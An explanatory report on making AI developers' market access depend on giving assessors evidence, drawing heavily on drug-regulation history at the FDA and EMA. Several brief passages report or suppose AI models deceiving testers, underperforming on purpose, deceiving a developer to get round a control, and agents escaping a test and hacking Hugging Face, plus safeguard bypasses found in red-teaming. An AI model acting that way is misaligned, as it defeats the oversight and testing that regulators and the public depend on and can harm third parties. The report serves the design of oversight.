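# Making AI developers' market access depend on disclosing evidence

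## What does it mean to trade market access for evidence?

A market-access condition is a rule that lets a company release, sell or keep selling a product in a jurisdiction only if it provides specified evidence about that product. For example, a drug company that wants to sell a medicine in a country gives the regulator there its trial data, much of which it would otherwise keep private. Researchers, campaigners and some legislators now propose similar conditions for advanced AI models. The company that trains a model (the developer) would gain or keep the right to sell it by giving evidence to an assessor. The assessor, who examines the evidence, could be a regulator, a government testing institute, a licensed auditor or an international panel.

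The bargain depends on the government controlling something the developer wants. A government may have little hold over a company that trains its models abroad, but it can decide what is sold at home. That power matters to countries that use AI models but build few of the leading ones. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that the most advanced models mostly come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

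### What outsiders cannot see

Most outside assessments rely only on the publicly released model and what its developer publishes about it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders therefore rarely learn the precise conditions of a developer's tests, whether the results hold beyond those tests, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Some developers give outsiders more access, usually under private contracts, but the developer can then influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

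The UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, have used deeper access to examine some models before release. They found safety issues that the developers then addressed.

Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become a poorer guide over time. Developers may keep some dangerous systems for their own staff or for selected customers, so tests of the public product would miss them. Developers already withhold details about chemical, biological and nuclear threats to avoid helping attackers. Systems that combine several interacting models are harder to understand from their final answers. A more capable model might deceive its testers or perform badly on purpose, and someone who sees only its answers could easily miss this.

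### The kinds of evidence at issue

The table gives one example of each main kind. Several come from *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which lists what developers could report about cyber and biological risks. Others come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the evaluation group METR's guide for developers' staff to existing rules.

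| Kind of evidence | Plain example | What an assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation results | The scores, code and data from a test of whether a model can explain how to make a controlled pathogen | Compare the published summary with the test behind it |
| Safeguard tests | A record of which tricks got the model to answer requests that it should refuse | Judge how much effort a misuser would need |
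| Training data records | A list of datasets, with a note on whether the developer left out papers on dangerous biology | Judge what the model could have learned |
| Incident logs | A report that a model deceived its developer to get round a control | Learn about failures outside planned tests |
| Access to the model itself | A connection to a version of the model with few safeguards | Run new tests instead of relying on the developer's |

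Model access is the most demanding for a developer to provide, because the assessor needs time and facilities as well as permission. The code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance with the EU AI Act recommends at least twenty business days of access before release, according to Kodama and Chen. It also lists the model's internal activations and written reasoning among the things evaluators may need, as far as security allows.

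Some of the evidence concerns the company rather than a product. California requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October 2026 that firms should also have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A rule about sales is poorly suited to this kind of evidence because a company may use a model internally without ever putting it on the market.

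### Four strengths of condition

Under approval regulation, the strictest arrangement, a developer must carry out prescribed tests, file the results and get the assessor's agreement before releasing a model. Missing data therefore count against the company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, recommends licensing the most advanced general-purpose systems, with the "burden of proving the system's suitability for release resting on the developer". A voluntary review can involve the same tests. In June 2026, for instance, OpenAI agreed to let the US government examine its models before release under an executive order that does not compel it to (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The two arrangements differ when the developer and the assessor disagree, because under voluntary review developers "can walk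 away at any time", as Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way.

A filing due at release is a lighter demand. The developer must deliver an organised package of evidence by the time the model goes on sale, but does not have to wait for a verdict. The assessor gets the material on a date set by law, though the model may already be in use by then. Choosing that date is difficult. Kolt and colleagues ask whether the duty should begin a certain number of days before or after deployment, or when a model crosses some threshold of capability or risk, which may be harder to define. A developer that shares evidence voluntarily decides for itself when to do so, and can leave out a model that did badly.

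A duty to answer requests after release lets the assessor ask questions for as long as the product is on sale. This suits AI better than a single inspection because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Without such a duty, an assessor may have to rely on the developer's willingness to answer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then had to ask the AI minister in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) what reporting requirements covered such events and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary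 cooperation does not guarantee that incidents are disclosed.

A power to withdraw a product gives developers a stronger reason to meet the other demands, though it produces no evidence by itself. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation of its AI safety law, but losing a whole market would be far more serious for the biggest companies. With voluntary sharing, the developer alone decides whether to take a model off sale after a worrying finding.

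A government can also withdraw market access on very little evidence. In June 2026 a US export control directive effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way round the model's safeguards. Sexton objects that no systematic evaluation came first, and that the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would connect the power to withdraw access to reports from licensed private auditors, who would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

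A country can combine all four, as drug regulators do. Britain had none of them for frontier models when its voluntary arrangement faltered in September 2026. Under that arrangement, the AI Security Institute had typically tested new models before release. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By 11 October the Telegraph was reporting that Washington had dropped the request. The Straits Times covered the reversal in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Both accounts rest on press reports that the companies had not confirmed.

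If the reports are right, the developers held back at least partly because another government asked them to, and they had no British legal duty to cite in response. A market-access condition would have created one, but it might also have left the companies facing incompatible demands from two governments.

### In confidence or in public

"Disclosure" can mean giving evidence to an assessor who must protect it, or publishing it for everyone, including rivals and attackers. California's law requires both. Large developers must publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but send their summaries of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

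Trading market access for evidence mainly concerns disclosure in confidence. Developers already publish a fair amount, including system cards, which describe a model's behaviour and risks, but they have some reason to withhold much of what assessors still lack. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and add that interpreting them takes expert judgment. Publishing a full account of how a model can help someone make a pathogen would help people who want to make one. A company also loses much less commercially by showing its training methods to a regulator than by showing them to competitors, so a regulator can require more evidence in confidence before the company would rather give up the market.

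Kolt and colleagues call one version of this differential disclosure. Only governments would receive information about how developers build and deploy their models. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to other participating developers and independent experts. A shared incident report, for example, would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods and data. A developer might tell only some government agencies about a dangerous capability. Some information is hard to categorize. A technique that makes a model behave safely may also help make it a good product, in which case it is unclear whether rivals should see it.

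When evidence is confidential, the public has to trust the assessor rather than the developer, so the choice of assessor matters. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients of the evidence to have secure systems, technical competence, independence and the legal authority to act. Assessors also need enough money, and Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment and calls for at least $100 million a year. To keep the public informed, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing summaries or redacted reports, with the full version going to company boards, executives and in some cases regulators.

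### Who proposes it, and in what words

Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, stated the idea most directly in March 2026, writing that "transparency should be a requirement for market access". His article for the university, *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, is about developers who exploit differences between national rules. Marwala proposes that developers keep "governance passports", which are "auditable records that detail how AI models are trained, tested, evaluated and monitored". International bodies would help develop the measures and the means of verification, and countries would recognise one another's core safety standards. Marwala does not specify who would read the passports or whether a country would check them before a model went on sale, so the proposal could mean anything from a filing to a full licence.

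Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for audits using non-public information, though they do not call for a general ban on selling unaudited models. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have "deep, secure access to non-public information" and would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

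The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company provides. The next, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and relies less on company statements. At the highest level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so whoever receives a dossier cannot yet fully trust it. The proposal suggests using insurance and government purchasing to encourage take-up. A purchasing rule is a narrow market-access condition, since it closes off one large customer and leaves the rest of the market open.

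Kolt and colleagues describe a voluntary scheme and a regulatory one. In the voluntary scheme, developers would receive information from others only if they contributed their own. Companies might also pay a bond in advance and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Under regulation, the law could shield companies from liability arising from what they report and punish deliberate or negligent misreporting. One obstacle they identify is that a developer may refuse to share information without assurance that its competitors will do the same. This strengthens the case for compulsion, because a condition on every seller in a market would provide that assurance, at least within that market.

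Sexton wants the United States to require vetting of AI models and bar the public release of any that fail. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the country's framework, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the absence of safety evidence before release.

### The main doubts

Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, rejected mandatory independent testing in December 2026, saying that unilateral rules could lose the country access to overseas technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Marwala warns that developers may move their work to places with looser rules. Kolt and colleagues warn that requiring companies to disclose test results may deter some of them from testing rigorously. Sexton, who supports compulsory review, concedes that government approval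 could be slow and that a White House could use it for purposes other than safety.

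## How did drug regulators come to receive companies' confidential data?

American drug companies have had to show the government data before selling a new medicine since 1938, and to prove that it works since 1962. Both times, Congress was already considering stronger rules but passed them only after a medicine had killed or injured many people. Companies now give regulators far more data than they publish. In return, they get access to the market, protection for their trade secrets and a period in which competitors cannot rely on their test data.

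### From honest labels to proof

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, banned misbranded and adulterated drugs but let companies sell without first submitting any information. To remove a product, officials had to prove that its label was false. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), a history written for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s magazine, describes how little this achieved. The Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims about whether a treatment worked. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only where the seller intended to defraud, so officials had to show that the seller knew the product was worthless. The government lost its case against a former shirt salesman who sold horsetail weed extract as a diabetes treatment, despite presenting the death certificates of diabetics who had used it.

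A bill to replace the law then stalled in Congress for five years. In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. The company had not tested the product for safety, and no law required it to. Meadows reports 107 deaths, while *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* reports 105, and many of the dead were children.

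Under the 1938 Act, a manufacturer had to file an application showing that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not act within 60 days, the company could sell the drug without the agency's approval. The agency's official history, FDA's *Part II*, nevertheless describes this as premarket approval.

That default was still in force in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, refused to approve it because the safety evidence was more anecdotal than clinical, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Each time she found the application incomplete, the company had to send more information and the 60 days began again. By 1962, the drug had caused thousands of children in other countries to be born with missing or shortened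 limbs.

Kelsey's refusal did not fully protect Americans, because the law placed few controls on testing drugs on patients. The company had already given thalidomide to 1,200 doctors, and about 20,000 Americans took it. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes this as an unregulated clinical trial. The FDA linked the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States.

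Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on drug prices and extravagant advertising, and pharmacologists had told him that most studies of effectiveness were poor. Public anger over thalidomide led both houses to pass his bill unanimously in October 1962. Companies now had to provide substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug worked. They also had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug, and could no longer sell it once the FDA's review deadline had passed without a decision. The agency also had to assess whether the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 worked.

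Companies already had to show that their drugs were safe. The new law, though prompted by thalidomide's safety failure, also required them to prove that their drugs worked. This requirement came from Kefauver's older campaign, and it probably did more than any other change to create the evidence that regulators hold today. The law professor Amy Kapczynski, whose argument appears in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), points out that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies would not produce much of the evidence they now file if they could sell their drugs without it.

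### What a company files

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company submits a new drug application, or NDA. The federal rules in the eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* require reports of every study of the drug that the company sponsored, plus any other relevant information it has obtained from any source. The company must include controlled trials that it stopped early or never analysed in detail, with the protocol (the trial plan) and a brief account of the results. It must also list any countries where the drug has been withdrawn over safety or effectiveness.

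Separate technical sections cover manufacturing, animal and laboratory studies, how the human body absorbs and clears the drug, the clinical trials and the statistics. The manufacturing section is probably among the most useful to a competitor, since it describes how the company makes and purifies the active substance. The FDA can also ask for samples large enough to run each test three times, and use them to check the company's laboratory methods.

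The application must include data on each patient in each well-controlled trial, although the FDA can agree in advance to leave out tables it does not need. For anyone who died during a study, or left it because of an adverse event, the company must normally send the full case report form, which is the trial's record of that person. This applies even if no one believes the drug was to blame, and even if the patient took a placebo. Reviewers can therefore examine a death themselves instead of accepting the company's view of its cause.

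After applying, the company still has to update its safety information, first at four months and again if it resubmits after a rejection. Reviewers can also ask for more patient records, and if the company takes longer than 30 days to provide them, the FDA may extend the review. That can delay the product's launch, so the company has a reason to respond promptly.

Patient-level data let the FDA's statisticians rerun the company's analysis or run a different one. If many of the patients who felt worse left a trial early, analysts have to assume how those patients would have fared, and a generous assumption can make a weak drug look effective. A researcher interviewed for *Strategies for obtaining unpublished drug trial data* (2013) praised the FDA for doing its own analyses of individual patients and trying several ways of handling those who dropped out. Journal articles report averages, which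 aren't enough to do this.

Reviewing companies' data takes staff. Critics complained for years that the FDA was too slow, and in 1992 Congress made companies pay fees towards the cost of review. Meadows reports that the agency increased its reviewing staff by 60% and committed to completing reviews in ten months by 2002. The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which gives them influence over their regulator.

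### Europe relied on companies' own analyses

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for sale throughout the EU. For most of its history it has seen less raw data than the FDA. *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence* (2012) describes European applications as mainly text, with aggregate results based on the company's own statistics. In *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* (2014), Thomas Lang wrote that the EMA's committee was reaching its opinions without access to electronic patient-level data.

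The EMA did receive clinical study reports, the long documents that companies write about each trial. Under a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators agree on common formats, such a report contains the full protocol, the statistical plan, results for all outcomes and listings of individual patients. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* (2012) notes that these listings need not be a computer-ready database. A reviewer could look up one patient but not easily repeat the company's calculations.

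European law already allowed regulators to ask for the underlying data. In September 2022 the EMA began a pilot, in which companies submitted data voluntarily, to find out what regulators would gain by using it. The interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* (2024), covers the first five applications. Of the participants who answered a survey, 83% saw added value in having the data from the start. They said it revealed patterns hidden in the summaries and let reviewers answer some questions without going back to the company. They thought detailed analysis was most useful for complicated applications and for drugs whose benefits and risks were in dispute. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because it consists of participants' opinions after five cases and doesn't show how many decisions the data changed.

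The pilot also showed why regulators may not use a legal power to request data. Expertise varied widely between national agencies, and the network needed more statistical programmers and biostatisticians. Psarelli's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) reported ten applications by June 2025. According to the EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of an April meeting, the pilot was to run until the end of 2026. New EU pharmaceutical legislation will then require companies to submit electronic trial data with most first applications for EU-wide approval.

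### What companies get in return

The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's strength to its control over entry to the market, and finds that the agency has much less power, and a worse record, once a drug is on sale. The FDA sometimes approves a drug for a serious disease based on early signs, such as shrinking tumours, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. The company already has the sales it wanted by the time it has to do so.

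Even with market access at stake, companies might not file if doing so gave their formulas to competitors. The FDA's confidentiality rule therefore protects an application from the start. Under the 2001 text of the rule, *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an application*, the agency would not reveal that an application existed until it had told the company that the drug was approvable, unless the company had already made the application's existence public. Once its existence was public, the agency could release only a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data before approval, for instance for a meeting of outside advisers. After approval, a summary of the evidence became public, as did the correspondence between the agency and the company, but manufacturing methods and exact formulas stayed secret.

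The rule also let anyone request the full safety and effectiveness data from the trials once the company abandoned the drug, a rejection became final, or a generic copy could lawfully be approved, unless there were extraordinary circumstances. By the time copies are legal, the trial data have lost much of their commercial value.

In practice the FDA has released less than this suggests. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA*, published in December 2025 by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, lists clinical study reports among the documents that the agency should disclose but does not, even after approval. The FDA's own practice is part of the obstacle. US freedom of information law exempts commercial information that a company keeps confidential and that the agency has promised, expressly or by implication, to protect. CSPI argues that the FDA could avoid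 making that promise by saying at the time of filing which documents it will release. Some of the secrecy also protects very little. CSPI cites a study in which companies had themselves disclosed 97.6% of the information about applications that the FDA was treating as confidential in 2016, mostly through press releases and stock market filings.

Even if a regulator keeps a company's trial data secret, a competitor can still benefit commercially if the regulator relies on that data to approve a copy of the drug. Data exclusivity prevents this for a fixed period. Unlike a patent, it does not stop a competitor from running its own trials and applying with those results, though the cost makes this unattractive.

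In 1984 Congress passed a law that opened the way for generic drugs. Makers of generics no longer had to repeat the original trials, only to show that their product delivered the same amount of the active ingredient at the same rate. In exchange, makers of new drugs got exclusivity, normally five years for a new active ingredient and three for new clinical studies that were essential to an approval. Congress has since used exclusivity to obtain evidence that companies had little reason to produce. For example, a company that studies its drug in children can receive six more months.

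The EU has given companies more protection. Under its existing system, as Mondaq explains, nobody else can refer to the filed data for eight years, and generic versions must then stay off the market for another two, sometimes three. The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform on 25 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026) describes the new terms as eight years of data protection and one of market protection, extendable to a total of eleven. The main regulation will apply 24 months after it enters into force, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The reform thus shortens the protection that every new drug receives by a year, while also requiring companies to submit electronic trial data. European legislators evidently expect companies to keep filing on less generous terms, but nobody can test that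 until the rules apply.

### What Article 39.3 requires

Data protection became part of world trade law in 1994, through the agreement on intellectual property known as TRIPS. Article 39.3 covers undisclosed test or other data that governments require as a condition of approving pharmaceuticals or agricultural chemicals for sale. It applies only if the products use "new chemical entities" and producing the data took "considerable effort". Governments must protect these data "against unfair commercial use". They must also protect them against disclosure, except where disclosure is "necessary to protect the public" or steps are taken to prevent unfair commercial use.

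The article does not define unfair commercial use, set a number of years or mention exclusivity. The United States and the EU have argued that the article requires a period during which regulators may not rely on the original data to approve a competing drug. Many developing countries, and scholars such as Carlos Correa, read it as a ban on dishonest conduct, such as stealing the data. On that reading, a regulator can approve a generic by comparing it with a drug already on sale. The United States brought a World Trade Organization complaint against Argentina over this issue, and the two countries settled in 2002 without agreeing on what the article meant.

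The wording on disclosure gives governments more freedom to publish the data than companies sometimes suggest. A country that already stops competitors from relying on the data has a good argument that it may publish them, because it has taken steps against unfair commercial use. National law may be stricter. In the United States, for example, the Supreme Court treated some of what companies file as property in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, a case about pesticide data.

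### What the filings revealed

Because companies had to send the FDA all their trials, researchers could use the agency's files to find out what was missing from medical journals. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked as an FDA reviewer, and colleagues did this in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched for a published article on each trial. The reviews were a useful standard because companies had told the agency in advance which outcome they would measure and how, so they could not change the main outcome afterwards without the reviewers noticing.

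The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were never published in a journal, 11 were published in a way that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and only three were published as negative. A doctor reading the journals would therefore have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive.

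The published articles exaggerated the average benefit of the drugs by about a third. Every drug still did better than placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials. The study could not show whether articles were missing because companies had not submitted them or because journals had rejected them.

Turner and different colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 for four newer antidepressants, using 30 trials. The FDA had judged 15 of them positive, and journals had published all 15. Of the other 15, seven were published as negative, six were unpublished and two were published as if they were positive, which was an improvement on the earlier drugs. The published record still exaggerated the drugs' effect, but by about half as much as before. By then more trials were registered publicly and researchers were watching for missing results, so the improvement cannot be credited to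 drug regulators alone.

Companies' public statements about rejected drugs left out even more. When the FDA declines to approve an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing its reasons. These letters were confidential, so only someone inside the agency could compare them with what companies told investors and patients. In 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters sent between 2008 and 2013 with the companies' press releases. The companies had issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and for another 13, the press release matched none of the FDA's reasons.

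The press releases contained 93 of the 687 statements that Lurie and colleagues identified in the letters, or 14%. Companies were more open about the FDA's requests for new clinical trials, disclosing 19 of 32. But seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who had taken the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. Lurie later became president of CSPI, which has continued to press the FDA for disclosure.

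### Regulators knew, and the public did not

These studies show that the filing requirement gave the regulator the negative results before it decided. It was much less help to doctors choosing between approved drugs, or to other public bodies paying for them.

Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug, made access to trial data a political issue. Governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling it for a pandemic, partly because they believed it would prevent serious complications and hospital admissions. That belief relied heavily on a 2003 article that combined ten company-funded trials, only two of which had appeared in full in peer-reviewed journals. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed this out to the Cochrane researchers who reviewed the evidence on influenza drugs. They asked Roche for the missing data and spent more than four years trying to get all of it. The FDA had examined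 the trials itself, and the American label warned that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications.

The Cochrane team eventually obtained full clinical study reports and published its conclusions in 2014. It found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3 and caused nausea and vomiting, but found no good evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions. The following year, another group reanalysed patient-level data with indirect funding from Roche and concluded that the drug did reduce admissions among people who actually had influenza. Fuller access did not resolve the disagreement, but both sides could now cite data from the trials.

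The EMA had begun to give outsiders access to its files by then. Danish researchers had asked it for the trial reports on two slimming drugs, and complained to the European Ombudsman when it refused. In 2010 the agency adopted a policy of releasing such documents on request once it had finished its assessment. *Barriers to and facilitators of interventions to counter publication bias* (2014) records that in November 2012 the agency also committed to publishing trial data without waiting for a request.

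The result was Policy 0070, which the EMA adopted in October 2014. Under it, the EMA publishes clinical study reports from applications submitted from 2015 onwards, including applications that it rejected or that companies withdrew. Companies can propose deletions to protect commercially confidential information, but the EMA decides whether to accept them. Readers have to agree not to use the reports to get a drug approved. The EMA planned to publish patient-level data later but has not done so. It also stopped publishing most reports in 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed gradually from 2023.

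Two companies asked the EU's courts to rule that such reports are confidential by default. PTC Therapeutics wanted to stop the EMA from releasing a clinical study report on its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology studies of a flea and tick treatment for dogs. An advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice before it rules, supported the companies' argument, but the court rejected it in January 2020. It held that the EMA could examine each document on its merits, and that a company had to identify the passages it wanted to protect and explain how their release would harm it, rather than rely on a general fear that competitors might benefit.

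The rulings put the burden of justifying secrecy on the company, at least after the agency has made its decision. Companies still resist publication, partly because a competitor might use a published report in a country that offers no data exclusivity.

Access to reports has also led to little independent checking. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (2022) notes that researchers have published few reanalyses of randomised trials, and that entirely independent authors did only a minority of those. Reanalysis takes time and skill, and regulators employ staff to do it.

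Legal duties to publish have been less effective than the duty to file for approval. The EU requires those who run drug trials to post their results in a public registry. Formindep (2026), a French group that campaigns for independence from the drug industry, circulated figures on the first 234 phase II to IV trials that were due to report. Of these, 116 reported on time, 20 reported late and 98 had not fully reported. The comparison is inexact because many of these trials may never support an application. Still, a company does not automatically lose sales if it misses the registry's deadline, but it may if it leaves a trial out of its application.

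In the United States, the FDA began publishing its rejection letters in 2025. In July it released more than 200, all for drugs it later approved. In September it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and said it would publish new letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets and personal information before publication. Investors and patients can now check a company's account of a rejection against the FDA's reasons.

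The FDA's new openness may not last. Under the federal rule that CSPI quoted in December 2025, no data in a publicly known application were yet available for disclosure before approval. CSPI recommended changing the regulation to cover rejection letters and thought Congress might also have to change the law. Until the regulation or the law changes, a company could challenge the FDA's practice in court, and a future commissioner could end it.

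## How far does the drug precedent carry over to AI?

Under approval regulation, a regulator can both require tests of a product and refuse to allow its sale. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether this combination would work for the most advanced AI models, without taking a position on whether it has served medicine well. They think the necessary conditions may not exist yet but could develop.

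### What the drug system depends on

A regulator's power to decide whether a product can be sold and its power to require evidence strengthen each other. It can insist on a particular test because it needs the result to make its decision. It also tends to want more proof than the company would, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. These tests, rather than the agency's decision, account for most of the cost. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a company with a profitable drug wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next one. This incentive would probably be strong in AI, where developers replace their models often. It is much weaker if a rule only requires developers to report their test results, as a 2023 US executive order did for some models.

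Approval regulation also relies on conditions that are easy to take for granted in medicine. A drug is a particular molecule, so the regulator knows what the product is. It also knows which company is responsible for the drug and when trials are taking place, and it has a good idea of what might go wrong. Liver damage, for example, is a well-studied risk, and trials often include enough patients to estimate how common it is. Doctors and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely.

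Carpenter and Ezell find that AI fits these conditions poorly. The first difficulty is defining the product. A developer or customer can change a model's behaviour by training it further or by connecting it to software that lets it use tools, and it is unclear which of these changes create a new product that needs approval. This also makes evidence harder to combine. Thousands of patients taking the same pill provide data about one product, but incident reports about differently modified versions of a model may not.

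The possible harms are also much less certain. People can describe some of them but have no sound basis for giving them a probability, a situation that the economist Frank Knight distinguished from ordinary risk in 1921. Nobody has imagined some of the others. Testers who try to provoke a model into misbehaving, a practice called red-teaming, tend to cover scenarios they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

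Risks from AI can also spread in ways that most risks from drugs cannot. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, and a drug that never reaches the market harms hardly anyone. But someone could use an AI model to hurt people in a country that had refused it market access, and thieves could copy a model before its developer released it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval earlier, for instance before a large training run. They also think minimum rules shared by different countries would matter far more for AI than for drugs.

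Finally, a regulator has to know whether companies are doing the tests it requires. This is difficult even in medicine once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that by 2013 companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Close supervision can also take a large staff. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while AI developers face no similar supervision.

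Carpenter and Ezell still consider some version of approval regulation plausible, because drug regulation also began without these conditions. The 1906 law gave officials no veto over new drugs, and the science of clinical trials developed alongside the FDA's powers. Regulators could likewise learn what to measure from registration and reporting rules for AI. Weaker standards also don't always win. Europe once asked for less drug evidence than the United States, but later moved towards the American approach. The main difficulty with learning gradually, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the most severe AI harms might be hard to recover from.

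### A gate for models or for applications

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is more confident in *Safe before sale* (2023) that regulators could adapt the FDA's approach. It interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It recommends requiring approval just before a model becomes widely available, when reviewers can already identify some risks but those risks have not yet spread to the many products that companies may build on the model. Because other risks appear only in a particular use, such as healthcare, the institute would also require a second approval for high-risk applications.

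The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach suits applications better than the models they are built on. A reviewer can check whether a product for reading medical scans is accurate, but nobody can list everything people might do with a general-purpose model. For these models, AI Now would at least require developers to provide clear documentation that covers the training data. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide than drug regulation.

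Both institutes want documentation of the underlying model and closer review of risky uses, but they differ over whether to hold back the model itself. AI Now's approach is more convincing for judging whether a product works. It does much less about deliberate misuse, because a person who wants help making a pathogen will not seek approval.

AI Now also values approval for the evidence it produces. Its summary of an expert discussion, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, recommends designing AI rules to produce information as well as safer products. Requiring approval could push AI developers to do research they would otherwise skip, as FDA approval did with drug companies. In particular, AI Now wants evidence of what AI systems are good for, because regulators cannot weigh harms against benefits that nobody has measured well.

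This effect is less certain in AI than in medicine. AI developers already run many tests for their own purposes, so a disclosure requirement for market access would add the most new testing where they have little commercial reason to test. The requirement would also have to specify the tests, or developers might just submit results they already had.

### Is there an agreed test of success?

Before a drug trial begins, the company and the FDA agree on an endpoint, the outcome that will show whether the product works. For a heart stent, the endpoint could be the percentage reduction in major cardiac events. General-purpose AI has no equivalent, and the AI Now Institute points out that its developers rarely make claims specific enough to test. When developers red-team their own models, they also choose the methods and measures.

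Medicine offers a partial solution. In some fields, according to Carpenter and Ezell, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are early signs of benefit such as a shrinking tumour or lower blood sugar. Many AI safety tests already work in roughly this way. For example, a model's score on questions about pathogens is used to estimate the chance that it would help someone make one. But medical researchers can eventually check a surrogate against deaths and illnesses, while AI researchers have no record of catastrophes to check their tests against.

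The Ada Lovelace Institute would let regulators accept exploratory evidence until better standards exist, but developers would still be responsible for showing that their models are safe. This would let a scheme start sooner. It would also give regulators wide discretion, and developers might not know in advance how much evidence was enough.

### Can the evidence keep up with the product?

A drug stays the same after approval, while developers keep updating AI models and giving them new tools. The FDA already faces this problem with medical software, and lets a company file a "predetermined change control plan" describing the updates it expects to make. The company can then make those updates without seeking approval again, but needs new approval for a new use. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI developers and the businesses that build on their models to similarly document the changes they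 foresee. This would suit routine updates but help much less with changes made by customers the developer does not know, or with abilities nobody expected.

The FDA clears some medical devices by a quicker route because they resemble ones already on the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of "predicate creep", in which each device resembles the last but the newest differs greatly from the original. An AI developer could likewise make a series of small updates until the model on sale was very different from the last one anybody had fully examined.

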